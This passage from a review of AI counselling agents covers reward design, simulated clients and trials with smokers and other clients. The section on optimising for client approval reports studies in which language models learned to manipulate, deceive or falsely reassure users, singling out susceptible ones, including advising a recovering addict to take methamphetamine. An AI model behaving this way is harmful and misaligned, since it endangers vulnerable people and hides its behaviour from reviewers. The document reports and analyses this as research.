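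Albers and colleagues nevertheless see some support for the complex policies, especially in the last session and among smokers who felt involved in the activities. But they measured involvement after the sessions, so a good policy could already have raised it. The trial may also have had too little data to train the policies. Eight states and five persuasion types make 40 combinations, with an average of 13 observations each.

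*Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2023) also reports a second analysis, which used all 2,366 observations from 671 smokers. The three most informative answers were now whether smokers wanted to do the activity, whether they felt they needed to, and whether anything would remind them. Smokers who scored low on all three had an average reward of −0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, while those who scored high on all three averaged 0.25.

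The researchers then simulated the best policy, starting with equal numbers of smokers in each state. After 20 steps, about 63% were in the best state and 7% were still in the worst. After 100 steps, the average reward was 0.17 with the best policy, 0.02 with an average one and −0.13 with the worst. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers used the same data to choose the policy and to simulate the smokers. They also assumed that a message works as well the twentieth time as the first.

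This analysis made a rare comparison between a stage of change and more immediate measures. The three most useful background characteristics for predicting effort were conscientiousness, smoking status and the stage of change for becoming physically active. Together, they predicted effort with an average error of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for answers about the activity itself. The comparison used the stage for exercise, so the stage for smoking might have done better. The result still suggests that an agent could learn more by asking whether someone wants to do the next task than by assigning them a general stage.

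In two later studies, the group changed what the coach chose. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, used data from 542 smokers to choose which activity to propose. The reward was how far smokers built skills and knowledge that experts consider useful for quitting. In simulations, accounting for smokers' current competencies improved results by up to 22%, and considering which competencies smokers themselves found useful added another 13%. Activities meant to change smokers' beliefs about which competencies were useful probably had too little effect to be worth including. An agent may do better to start from what a client already finds useful than to try to change the client's mind.

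The other study, *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback* (Albers, Melo and colleagues, 2025), was about when a human coach should step in. Between chatbot sessions, 679 smokers and vapers had a 20% chance of receiving a message from a human coach. Receiving a message at some earlier point raised effort slightly (effect size 0.25). Each person's state combined how important they thought preparing to quit was, how confident they felt and how much they welcomed human feedback. In simulations, sending a message was the better choice in ten of the twelve states. In the other two, people already thought preparing to quit was very important but had little confidence or little wish for feedback.

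When messages were scarce, a policy that Albers and colleagues rewarded for people's effort sent messages to those who were already doing well and wanted feedback. Adding a reward for helping people who were struggling sent more messages to people who didn't want them. The choice of reward therefore also determines who gets help, even if the designers only meant to measure progress.

### Rewarding the counsellor's thoughts

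CAMI's researchers have since used reinforcement learning to make a faster agent. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model (three billion parameters) to write a private "thought" before each reply. In the thought, the model describes the client's beliefs, desires, intention, emotion and trust, then selects a counsellor move. The part on beliefs must name one of the five stages of change. A larger general-purpose model reads the thought and writes the reply.

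Counsellors do not write down their thoughts, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. They gave a language model the conversation and the counsellor's reply from high-quality AnnoMI sessions, and asked for thoughts that could have led to that reply. GPT-4o then wrote one reply using the thought and another without it. The researchers kept the thought if it brought the reply closer in meaning to the counsellor's. Otherwise, a model criticised and revised it, up to five times. This produced 31,444 thoughts for 2,322 replies. They are plausible explanations written after the fact, and the counsellors may have been thinking something else.

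The small model first learned to imitate these thoughts. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it wrote new thoughts and received the sum of three rewards:

- **Format:** 1 if the thought contained every required part, otherwise 0.
- **Alignment:** the share of six items that matched the reconstructed thought, namely the counsellor move and the five judgements about the client.
- **Reasonableness:** a score from 0 to 1 from a general model trained on human preferences about reasoning.

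The maximum reward is 3. The stage is only part of the judgement about beliefs, so naming it correctly can add at most a sixth of a point. No part of the reward measures what happens to the client. The training scores each thought on its own, without waiting for the client's answer, so it leaves out the transition to a next state that the formal problem was supposed to capture.

The resulting agent, MindfulMI, motivated 49.5% of simulated clients when Llama 3 70B wrote the replies and 46.8% when GPT-4o did. Those rates are 1.6 and 6.3 points below CAMI's, but MindfulMI took about five seconds per turn, while CAMI took 47 and 33. Reinforcement learning added little to counselling quality. It raised the number of reflections per question from 1.04 to 1.13 with Llama and from 1.11 to 1.17 with GPT-4o, and raised ratings of MI quality by about 0.1 or less on a five-point scale. Yang and colleagues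 give success rates only for the version with both kinds of training. They tested no version that leaves out the client's stage of change, so its contribution is unknown.

Counselling experts judged MIThinker's assessments of clients' beliefs accurate 80% of the time. In one case, though, they preferred another model's reasoning because MIThinker's seemed too focused on moving the client to the preparation stage. Naming a stage can lead the counsellor to treat it as a target instead of a description of the client.

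### Training the client to be difficult

A learning agent can practise on a simulated client, but it may soon learn all it can from that client. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a coach model and a client model together in a system called DACT, described in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the coach's next message, and the client model's reply determines the next state.

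A language-model judge scores each coach message from 1 to 5 for empathy, encouraging change talk and softening sustain talk, three qualities taken from MITI. It first labels the client's latest message as engaged, ambivalent, resistant, emotional or informational, because a reply that suits one type of message may not suit another. It also checks for eight faults, including "premature planning". The labels let the judge account for the client's readiness message by message without using the stages of change.

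During training, the coach and client try several alternative messages at each turn, producing a tree of possible conversations. The value of a coach message is its own score plus the discounted average value of what follows. The coach learns to prefer a message that does at least as well as another on all three qualities and better on at least one. The client learns the reverse, preferring messages that lead to worse coaching.

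The trained coach, DACT, averaged 4.24 across four simulated clients. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.99 when its prompt included the scoring rules and 3.73 when it did not. DACT's largest lead, 4.25 to 3.33, came with a client produced by its own training. GPT-5.5 with the scoring rules outscored DACT with the ambivalent client, who most resembled MI's usual clients. Training with a changing client did matter, since a coach trained with a client that never changed stopped improving at about 3.1 on the hardest test, where DACT reached 4.25.

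The same judging method supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so DACT had thirteen rounds to learn which replies scored well. GPT-5.5 was given the rules but had no such training. One trained MI practitioner ranked a sample of replies without seeing the judge's preferences and largely agreed with them, but humans have not yet fully scored the sessions. The client's reward also doesn't measure realism, so a client that becomes harder to counsel may be exposing the coach's weaknesses or may only be behaving in ways that no real person would.

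### Punishing one fault and getting another

The most informative study of rewards for MI looks at how counsellors respond when clients argue against change. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) scored replies from 0 to 3 on two axes. Goal persistence is whether the reply keeps the conversation on the change the client came to discuss. Relational attunement is whether it reflects the client's position and respects their right to choose. Scores of 2 and 3 count as high, and there are four kinds of reply, depending on whether each score is high or low. A counsellor could give any of the four when Dennis objects that he never said he was quitting, "not with the winter timetable".

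| Kind of reply | Goal persistence | Relational attunement | Invented reply to Dennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling with resistance | High | High | "Winter is the wrong time, and the stairs still bother you. What would you like to do about that?" |
| Capitulation | Low | High | "Those shifts sound exhausting, and it's your decision. Let's leave smoking out of it." |
| Confrontation | High | Low | "There will always be a timetable. You need to stop before your lungs get worse." |
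| Collapse | Low | Low | "Winter is hard for everyone. Any plans for the weekend?" |

The researchers took 452 points in AnnoMI sessions where a client had just voiced sustain talk, and had three open models reply. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B confronted the client in 24% of its replies, Qwen3-8B in 35% and Qwen2.5-7B in 60%. The models capitulated, giving up on the subject, in only 3% to 8.5% of replies.

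Chen and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred replies always rolled with resistance. The rejected replies were confrontations, capitulations or a mixture, and included the model's own failures. A separate language model, which was not told which model wrote which reply, compared each new version's replies with the original model's on 142 test messages. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B as win rates, where 0.50 means no difference.

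| Change to the model | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| One added instruction, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Training on good replies only | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Penalising capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Penalising both faults | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Penalising confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Penalising confrontation made the model more respectful but less persistent in pursuing the goal. Goal persistence fell by a similar amount in the other two models, to 0.39 and 0.38, and in one of them attunement did not improve. Penalising capitulation had little effect, probably because the models rarely capitulated.

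One exchange in the study shows how this can matter. A client says he has five or six beers but spreads them over the whole evening. The original model points out that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about it. The version trained against confrontation avoids arguing by endorsing a false reassurance. It tells him that he has made a good point and that how he drinks matters more than the total.

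The prompt-only version received a single instruction to reflect the client's position, respect their autonomy without arguing, and keep the conversation's direction open. It improved attunement far more than any of the training did, with no clear loss of goal persistence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training causes the loss seen in the trained versions and that attunement does not require it. They may be right, but the 95% interval for the prompt-only version's goal persistence runs from 0.37 to 0.53, so it could have fallen as much as in the version trained against confrontation. Punishing confrontation cannot fully explain the loss, because training on good replies alone penalised nothing and still lowered goal persistence to 0.35.

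The models could still counsel after training. On the test messages, Qwen3-8B rolled with resistance in about 85% of its replies before training and 86% after it, and the difference between trained and untrained replies appeared only when the judge compared them side by side. The judge is also an imperfect measure. Three people with counselling training barely agreed on goal persistence (an average kappa of 0.13), partly because one of them scored pushy replies highly. When a majority of the three preferred one reply, the judge agreed with them 76% of the time on goal persistence and 71% on attunement.

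Loosening the setting that keeps the trained model close to the original made the trade-off larger. Goal persistence fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73. Training harder on a flawed reward can worsen the effects of the flaw, even while the reward score keeps rising.

### When the reward is the client's approval

Developers can collect approval more easily than any of these rewards, because a chatbot can ask for a thumbs-up after every reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so won approval. In one conversation, a trained model told a man recovering from methamphetamine addiction to take a small dose to get through his working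 week.

The models also learned to recognise which users would reward manipulative replies, even when only 2% would, and behaved properly with the rest. Further safety training and filtering by a language-model judge helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The researchers simulated the users and deliberately made some of them susceptible, so the experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in deployed products. Chen and colleagues cite a related result from Wen and colleagues (2025), in which training on human ratings taught a model to convince people that its answers were correct without making the answers more correct.

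For a counsellor agent, the danger is greatest with clients who want permission to carry on as they are. A drinker who is told that his evening beers are fine may well give a higher rating than one who is asked to think about them. An agent that estimates readiness, emotion and trust at every turn has much of the information needed to identify the clients who will reward such reassurance.

Average scores could easily hide mistreatment of a small share of clients. If an agent mistreats 2% of its clients, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different client, has a 36% chance of seeing no mistreatment (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 100 conversations, the chance is still 13%.

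## Testing counsellors on simulated clients

Most of the evidence for agents such as CAMI, MindfulMI and DACT comes from tests on simulated clients. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat. But a simulated client's attitude changes according to rules that researchers wrote, some of which use the stages of change. An agent that works with stages could succeed with such a client even if real people don't change in stages.

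### Why researchers simulate clients

Yang and colleagues generated 1,900 sessions to compare CAMI with four other counsellors, each running on two underlying models. Recruiting people for that many sessions would be slow and expensive and, according to Zhu and colleagues, would expose participants to counsellors that may not be competent.

Researchers can also start the same simulated client afresh with every counsellor, so that all the counsellors face equally difficult clients. Achieving this balance with real people takes random assignment and large groups.

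The main alternative is to give an agent part of a transcript and compare its next reply with the human counsellor's. This method penalises good replies that differ from the original, and the client in the transcript cannot react to what the agent says.

### Clients who agree too easily

Developers train language models to be helpful, which makes the models bad at playing someone who doesn't want help. Yang and colleagues had the same counsellor agent talk to several kinds of simulated client and compared the results with 86 AnnoMI sessions. Receptivity, scored from 1 to 5, is how open the client is to the counsellor.

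| Client | Average receptivity | Motivated by the 20th turn | Average turns until motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told only which behaviour is the problem | 4.42 | 100% | 6.6 |
| Given a full profile | 4.12 | 96% | 9.8 |
| Given a profile and a list of possible actions | 3.86 | 94% | 9.9 |
| Yang and colleagues' simulator | 3.32 | 69% | 18.6 |
| AnnoMI sessions | 3.27 | 48% | 27.6 |

One AnnoMI client is a teenager who has tried alcohol once or twice and hopes to play soccer at college. In the original session, he sees no link between drinking and soccer until the counsellor mentions sport, and he never agrees to a plan. When a language model played him with the full profile in its prompt, it brought up soccer unasked in its fourth message and decided to give up alcohol in its fifth. Almost any counsellor would succeed with a client like that, so it is no use for telling good counsellors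 from bad ones.

### Inside one simulator

Yang and colleagues' simulator makes its clients less agreeable by controlling what they can do at each turn. Each client's profile contains a hidden motive, obstructing beliefs and a preferred plan. After each message from the counsellor, the simulator goes through four steps:

1. **Stage.** To decide whether the client moves to contemplation or preparation, a language model gives the counsellor's message a percentage score for how far it mentions the motive or addresses the beliefs. A client in preparation ends the session once the two have discussed the preferred plan.
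2. **Action.** The simulator picks one of five actions that the stage allows. In precontemplation these are giving information, engaging politely, denying, blaming and downplaying.
3. **Information.** Some actions, such as blaming or hesitating, need a detail from the profile. The simulator selects a single detail so that the client doesn't reveal everything at once.
4. **Reply.** The language model writes a message that fits the stage, the action and the detail.

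The simulator averages two sets of probabilities, then draws the client's action at random from the result. One set is a language model's estimate of how likely each action is, given the conversation. The other is how often AnnoMI clients at the same stage and level of receptivity took each action. Suppose Dennis, the invented bus driver, were a simulated client in precontemplation with a receptivity of 2, and the counsellor had just asked about the depot stairs. If the language model put downplaying at 20% and matching AnnoMI clients downplayed 40% of the time, Dennis would have a 30% chance of downplaying the stairs.

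The receptivity scores come from GPT-4, which read each AnnoMI session five times and rated how openly the client shared information and accepted suggestions. Yang and colleagues averaged the five ratings and rounded down. Receptivity affects how a simulated client talks, but the rules for changing stage don't use it. A client with a score of 1 may deny and blame more than others, but it still starts to contemplate change as soon as the counsellor names its motive.

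The simulated clients kept to their profiles better than the alternatives. GPT-4 extracted a new profile from each generated session and checked it against the original. The motive matched in 73% of sessions, compared with 55% for the best alternative, and the preferred plan matched in 69%, compared with 57%. The advantage for beliefs was only three percentage points. The clients' receptivity correlated with that of the originals at 0.58, compared with 0.33 for the best alternative.

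Four of the paper's co-authors, with training or experience in counselling, also rated a small sample. When the researchers set receptivity to 1, 3 and 5, the raters' average scores were 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3, so the setting changed the client's receptivity as intended. A client prompted with a profile and a list of actions scored 5.0 at both the lowest and the highest setting. For realism, the raters gave the simulator 3.16 out of 5, the next best simulated client 2.50 and the AnnoMI clients 4.72.

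Even that top score is for sessions with actors playing the clients, so a simulator that matched the AnnoMI sessions perfectly would reproduce how the makers of training videos think clients behave. Real clients might take longer to agree to change, or might never agree.

### The answer built into the test

A simulated client of this kind is always in one of three stages. When an agent infers the stage correctly and the client then moves to the next one, the result shows only that the agent and the simulator use compatible definitions. The result would be the same if people did not change in stages, so it is not evidence that they do.

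The hidden motive likewise favours CAMI's topic search. CAMI's clients have their own modules for changing stage and choosing actions, and Yang and colleagues write that success comes when counsellor and client identify the underlying motive together. They also scored each reply's distance from that motive on a scale from 0, an exact match, to 3, outside the right broad area. With GPT-4o, the average was 2.60 without the topic search and 2.37 with it. Most of CAMI's replies were still far from the motive, yet the search raised the success rate by almost 15 percentage points. This would make sense if mentioning the motive once or twice is enough for success.

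When CAMI raised the topic, the simulated clients identified it correctly about 75% of the time if CAMI ran on GPT-4o and 70% if it ran on Llama, so some of the failures may have come from the clients' errors.

How the counsellor raises the motive may matter very little. In a sample session from Yang and colleagues, the counsellor tries to persuade the client by repeatedly arguing that drinking less would improve the client's fitness. The client replies, "You make a really good point," and moves to contemplation. An agent that recited one common reason for change per message might do well with such a client, although this would not be MI. Such an agent would be a good control in a future test. If CAMI did no better than the reciting agent, its success would be due to covering many topics.

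CAMI's test also left out the hardest clients, because every profile came from a session in which a human counsellor had succeeded. Some real clients will not change their minds that day whatever the counsellor does, and a good counsellor has to recognise when to stop. A test in which every client can be won over does not penalise an agent that never stops.

These tests can still expose faults. If an agent keeps talking about health to a simulated client who is worried about money, developers can fix the problem before real people use the agent. But success with a simulated client is less informative than failure, because real people may have several motives, or none that they could name.

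### Evoke-Sim

Zhu and colleagues built a stricter simulated client, Evoke-Sim, for counsellors who help smokers. It tests only evoking, in three steps unrelated to the stages of change.

In the first step, the counsellor has to draw out at least one reason to quit and one barrier to quitting. In the second, the client's change score has to reach 3:

change score = change-talk messages − sustain-talk messages

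The score is the number of messages for change minus the number against, counted over the client's last ten messages since the second step began. A client with five messages for change, two against and three neutral scores 3, and so does one whose first three messages in that step all favour change. In the third step, the counsellor has to bring out a possible next action and then get the client to commit to changing.

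The client ends the conversation early if the counsellor does badly. It leaves if it has sent ten messages without both sides of its ambivalence coming out, or if the counsellor asks for next steps or a commitment three times before the third step. It also leaves if the change score falls to a limit that depends on the client's ratings for importance, confidence and readiness. The limit ranges from −3 for the least ready clients to −6 for the most ready. Dennis rated himself 8, 3 and 5, a total of 16, so a simulated Dennis would leave at −5.

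Evoke-Sim also controls what the client can reveal. At first, the model playing the client sees only the client's background. A separate program gives it at most one new reason, barrier or next step per message, and only if the counsellor has asked for that kind of information. A counsellor who asks for three or more kinds at once gets none. If the counsellor persuades or confronts, the client refuses to answer or argues for staying the same. This makes the client much harder to win over with a list of reasons.

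Zhu and colleagues extracted 83 usable profiles from 106 transcripts of real smokers talking to the chatbot MIBot. They tested three counsellors with Evoke-Sim and with a plain client that had the whole profile in its prompt. One counsellor was deliberately judgemental and confrontational, the second was MIBot, and the third, MI-Evoke, was MIBot with extra guidance on which move to make.

| Counsellor | Plain client commits | Evoke-Sim client commits | Evoke-Sim reasons revealed | Evoke-Sim barriers revealed |
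|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% | 1% | 38% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% | 32% | 90% |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% | 47% | 49% |

The plain client is so compliant that 89% of its conversations with a counsellor designed to be bad ended in a commitment. Evoke-Sim clearly separates the three counsellors. A language model applying MITI rated MIBot above MI-Evoke with the plain client (4.70 to 4.44), but below it with Evoke-Sim (3.81 to 4.37).

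However, MI-Evoke had a large advantage because, before every reply, it received the simulator's record of the client's current step, the goal of that step, the change score and the label of the client's last message. Its 99% shows that a counsellor who knows the rules can satisfy them. A fairer version would have to work out the client's state from the conversation, as counsellors of real people must.

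The confrontational counsellor's score of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Evoke-Sim's rules directly penalise confrontation. MIBot drew out 90% of the clients' barriers but only 32% of their reasons to quit, and its average final change score was −0.9. This could reflect a weakness in how MIBot counsels, or it could be a product of the rules, since real smokers sometimes volunteer a reason unprompted.

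Evoke-Sim's clients still often invent facts. Zhu and colleagues found that, with MIBot as the counsellor, 47% of messages from Evoke-Sim and 55% from the plain client contained facts that were not in the part of the profile the client could see. The figure for the real smokers was 7%, but the researchers had extracted the profiles from those smokers' transcripts, so a low figure was almost guaranteed.

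A client in Evoke-Sim cannot return to an earlier step. If it starts arguing against change after reaching the third step, it may eventually leave as its score falls, but it never goes back to needing to explore reasons first. Evoke-Sim therefore gives a counsellor little chance to show that it can go back with a client, as the agent next had to do when Dennis protested that he had never said he was quitting.

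### Two more simulators that use the stages of change

*MASC* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps nearly the same rules for changing stage as Yang and colleagues but uses much more computation for each reply. Three language models each draft a client message, read one another's drafts and revise their own, for five rounds in all. Judges then vote on whether the best draft shows the intended emotion, stage and action. If it doesn't, the models try again, up to twice, so one message can take up to 45 drafts.

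The extra work made the simulated clients more like those in the AnnoMI sessions. With the best set of models, 47% of MASC's clients were motivated by the 20th turn, against 48% in AnnoMI, but MASC's clients still took fewer turns on average (19.6 against 27.6). MASC used 38 profiles, but the AnnoMI figures are identical to those from Yang and colleagues' 86 sessions, so the simulated and original clients may not be the same set.

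Peng and colleagues built a simulated client that spends ten turns in precontemplation, the next ten in contemplation and the last ten in preparation, whatever the counsellor says. They measured how much each kind of simulated client differed from the AnnoMI clients in how often it was in each stage, with zero meaning an identical distribution. MASC scored 0.06 and Yang and colleagues' simulator 0.13. The fixed-schedule client scored 0.18, closer to the AnnoMI clients than those that relied on prompts alone, which scored between 0.35 and 0.59.

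The fixed-schedule client reaches preparation at turn 21 whatever the counsellor says. Yet its overall mix of stages looks more realistic than that of any client that relied on prompts alone. Matching this mix is therefore weak evidence that a client responds to counselling as a person would. The fixed schedule did fail on timing, because 94% of its clients were motivated by the 20th turn.

Simulated clients can also train people. In *GenAI for Social Work Field Education* (Sungarda, Liu and colleagues, 2026), social-work students counsel a chatbot client called SWITCH. The client moves through precontemplation, contemplation and preparation, which the researchers call "MI stages" although they come from the transtheoretical model. In precontemplation, the researchers instruct it to insist that nothing is wrong and never to admit a need to change. In contemplation, it may weigh the pros and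 cons but may not make a concrete plan.

To move the client on, the student must first earn enough points for counselling skills:

skill score = sum over all skills of weight × log(1 + number of uses)

A basic skill such as active listening has a weight of 2 in the first two stages. Using it once gives 2 × log 2, which is about 1.39 with natural logarithms and 0.60 with base 10. The client needs only 0.4 to become eligible for contemplation, so as the formula stands, a single "I see, tell me more" is enough. Whether the client moves on then depends almost entirely on a second check. A language model reads the student's conversation and a list of the client's pros and cons of changing, and decides whether the student has met the goals of the stage.

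A predictable client may suit a beginner practising reflections. But the experiments Sungarda and colleagues describe compare ways of recognising the student's skills, and don't test whether simulated clients move to the next stage when real ones would. Students who practise only with SWITCH might come to expect that a client who denies having a problem must become ambivalent before planning anything.

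### What a convincing client would have to do

Real clients can become less ready to change as well as more ready. In the drug-use trial, about a third of clients lost their commitment within a single session. This seems to conflict with the findings of Yang and colleagues, who saw no client slip back from contemplation to precontemplation in the AnnoMI sessions and argue that this is more likely to happen between sessions than within one.

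Yang and colleagues tried a version in which the client had a 30% chance of slipping back at each turn. If that chance applied at every turn, only about 17% of clients would get through five turns without slipping (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). They chose the 30% figure themselves because they had no data to estimate it from. A realistic client would be more likely to slip back after a clumsy question than after a good reflection. To measure that difference, researchers would need recordings of people deciding whether to change.

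A convincing client would also be able to skip stages. Many smokers say they quit without planning to, but a client that follows Yang and colleagues' rules cannot go from "I feel fine" to throwing away its cigarettes in one message. The counsellor must first mention the client's motive and then address its beliefs. A test with such clients would reward an agent for patiently leading everyone through contemplation, but not for spotting a sudden decision and helping the person act on it.

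MIBot counselled both the real smokers behind Zhu and colleagues' 83 profiles and the simulated versions of them, so researchers could check whether the simulated clients who ended with the most change talk correspond to the smokers who did. They should compare individuals as well as averages, since even a simulated client whose replies don't depend on what the counsellor says can get an average roughly right. A better test would be to set aside some smokers' transcripts, show the simulator only the first half of each, and see whether it predicts how the second half went.

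A simulator meant for comparing counsellors also has to produce the same ranking as tests with real clients. Researchers could check this by testing several agents on both simulated and real clients and comparing the rankings. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established whether success with Evoke-Sim predicts success with human clients.

Researchers testing whether stage inference helps should use a simulated client that has no stages of its own. The client's readiness could rise and fall gradually, at rates estimated from real sessions, with no thresholds at which its behaviour suddenly changes. Researchers could then repeat the comparison of CAMI with and without stage inference. If CAMI did better with it, the advantage could not have come from using the same stages as the client.

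## Results with real people

Studies of counsellor agents with real people have measured three outcomes: whether the agent keeps to motivational interviewing, whether people become readier to change, and whether they change their behaviour. An agent can do well on one and badly on another. Most studies don't measure behaviour change, and no published trial appears to have compared a stage-guided agent with the same language model without stage guidance.

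### MIBot

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* gives results for 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Each had one typed conversation with MIBot, which runs on GPT-4o, and the median conversation took 19 minutes. They rated themselves on the three readiness rulers beforehand, straight afterwards and a week later.

| Ruler (0 to 10) | Before | Straight after | One week later | Change over the week |
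|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 |

After one week, the smokers rated quitting as more important and were more confident that they could do it, and these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. They were hardly readier to start, and that small gain could be due to chance. Over the week, they kept nearly all of their initial gain in confidence but lost more than half of their gain in readiness.

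The researchers also asked about quit attempts, meaning conscious attempts to go at least 24 hours without smoking. Of the 106 smokers, 34 had made an attempt in the week before the conversation, and 37 made one in the week after. Fifteen of those 37 had not made an attempt the week before, while 12 of the original 34 did not try again. An increase this small is no evidence of an effect. But a week is a short time, and a smoker who had set a quit date for the following month would be counted as having made no attempt.

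Everyone in the study talked to MIBot, so nobody knows how much their confidence would have risen without it. The way the researchers chose the smokers probably produced part of the rise. From 159 volunteers they kept mainly those who rated their confidence at five or lower. Some of those people were probably having a bad day and would have given a higher rating a week later anyway. This effect is called regression to the mean, and its expected size is roughly:

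rise without any treatment = (1 − *r*) × (average of all volunteers − average of those chosen)

Here *r* is the correlation between two ratings given a week apart. If the average rating across all the volunteers had been 4.5 and *r* were 0.7, the chosen smokers would have gained about 0.5 points without a chatbot. Both values are invented, but they suggest that regression to the mean explains some, but probably not all, of the 1.7 points.

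The smokers who started with the least confidence gained the most. Those who began at zero or one gained 2.2 points on average, those who began at four or five gained 1.5, and the three who began higher lost 1.7. This pattern would appear if the chatbot helped the least confident smokers most, but regression to the mean would also produce it. The researchers add that participants may have given the answers they thought would get them paid.

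An earlier version of MIBot, which asked scripted questions and used a much older language model only to write reflections, offers a rough comparison. Among 100 smokers who used it, average confidence rose by 1.3 points in a week. The newer version's gain was 1.7 points, but the difference could be due to chance. The two studies took place at different times with different people, so comparing them is no substitute for a randomised trial. Smokers rated the newer version as far more empathetic (42 out of 50, against 36), but their confidence did not clearly rise more. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from spending twenty minutes answering questions about one's smoking, regardless of who or what asks them.

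Smokers' opinions of the new version were also mixed. Although 92% enjoyed the conversation, only 66% found it helpful. They gave it some of its lowest marks for helping them make a plan, which it had been instructed to postpone until the smoker was arguing less for continuing to smoke.

### One model with two sets of instructions

Unlike the MIBot study, *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* compared its counsellor, CounselLLM, with the plain model it was built on, Llama 3 8B. CounselLLM was given instructions to act as an MI counsellor, background material on MI, the transtheoretical model and diet, and examples of good replies. The 24 participants each talked to both agents for about ten minutes, and the researchers varied the order of the two conversations.

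All participants were in the contemplation stage for healthy eating. Before and after each conversation, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their diet immediately. Their ratings rose with both agents but rose more with CounselLLM, and the difference was highly significant.

The researchers found no such difference in people's knowledge of healthy eating, or in how they saw the risks of a poor diet and the benefits and difficulties of a better one. The finding about knowledge is weak because the test measured ideas per word in a two-minute spoken answer. Someone who had learned new facts but explained them at length could have scored lower than before.

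What people said during the conversations fits the rise in intention. In the last third of the conversations with the plain model, the researchers counted 20 sustain-talk responses and 19 neutral ones. In the last third with CounselLLM, they counted no sustain talk and 19 statements of commitment. Over all the conversations, CounselLLM gave 124 affirmations and the plain model gave 23.

Participants complained that the plain model wrote long, technical paragraphs and asked few questions. CounselLLM may have done better because it was more pleasant to talk to, and a friendly agent that wrote short replies without any MI might have done as well. The participants also knew that researchers were watching their screens, and they gave their second rating immediately after the conversation. Nobody checked what they ate afterwards.

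### How well agents keep to MI

MIBot's developers used AutoMISC to compare their chatbot with demonstrations of good human counselling. AutoMISC classed 98% of MIBot's utterances as consistent with MI, against 92% for the human counsellors, but MIBot made fewer reflections per question (1.3 against 2.3). GPT-4o both wrote MIBot's replies and classified them, and the 98% includes closed questions, which the MISC manual does not class as consistent with MI.

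*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Aimi, an exercise coach that runs on Llama 3.3 70B, with a human coach and an older scripted chatbot. An independent expert did the coding. The human coach was a member of the research group who had taken a ten-hour online course in MI and a two-day refresher. The scripted chatbot's users picked their replies from a menu. Aimi works through the four tasks of MI in order and can return from planning to evoking, but it does not use the stages of change.

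Eighteen adults in Singapore talked to all three coaches by text, for about 20 minutes each, while pretending to be physically inactive. Two-thirds of them actually met the guideline of 150 minutes of exercise a week.

| Median result | Aimi | Human coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
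| Change talk, as a share of change and sustain talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Expert's overall rating of the coach (1 to 7) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Participants' rating of how far the coach motivated them (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Aimi drew out significantly more change talk than either of the others. Its lead over the human coach in reflections could be due to chance. The expert gave both an overall rating of 4, which means average competence. The human coach was a beginner, so the study does not show how Aimi compares with an experienced counsellor.

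Participants' ratings of their own motivation did not differ significantly between the three coaches, even though the scripted chatbot was much weaker at MI. The study had only 18 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference, but it does not support the idea that closer adherence to MI makes people more motivated.

Participants' views on reflections also differed from the standards in the coding manuals. Aimi made fewer than one reflection per question, below the MITI threshold for a fair ratio, yet the most frequent complaint was that it reflected too much. One man said that it "repeated my sentences all the time" and that this became annoying. Others wanted suggestions but got more questions. Some participants lost interest while waiting for the human coach, who took a median of 38 seconds to reply, while Aimi took about five.

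People pretending to have a problem may also be easier to persuade. Of what clients said for or against change, change talk made up 91% among Aimi's role-players and 59% among real smokers talking to MIBot. The behaviours and coding methods differed, so this gap is only suggestive, but it resembles the gap between simulated clients and the clients in AnnoMI.

Two other studies from 2026 examined MI competence more closely, without clients who wanted to change. Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, gave GPT-4o mini the conversation up to each of 3,706 therapist turns and asked it for the next reply. Its replies averaged 0.29 for similarity to the therapists' own, on a scale from 0 (unrelated in meaning) to 1 (identical in meaning). A language model prompted to judge how well each reply suited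 the conversation gave an average of 0.72 out of 1. The two scores were unrelated. The low similarity is weak evidence about competence, because a good reply can differ completely from the therapist's. The higher score is also hard to interpret, because the researchers did not score deliberately bad replies for comparison.

Both scores fell by an average of 0.0005 per turn, or about 0.01 over an average session of 24 turns. This is negligible, though Teferra and colleagues see it as a possible sign that models lose track of the conversation. Their examples of poor matches are more informative. In these, the therapist was often clarifying a point or closing the session, while the model kept reflecting and empathising at greater length. An agent that does this may give a series of acceptable MI replies but fail to stop at the right time.

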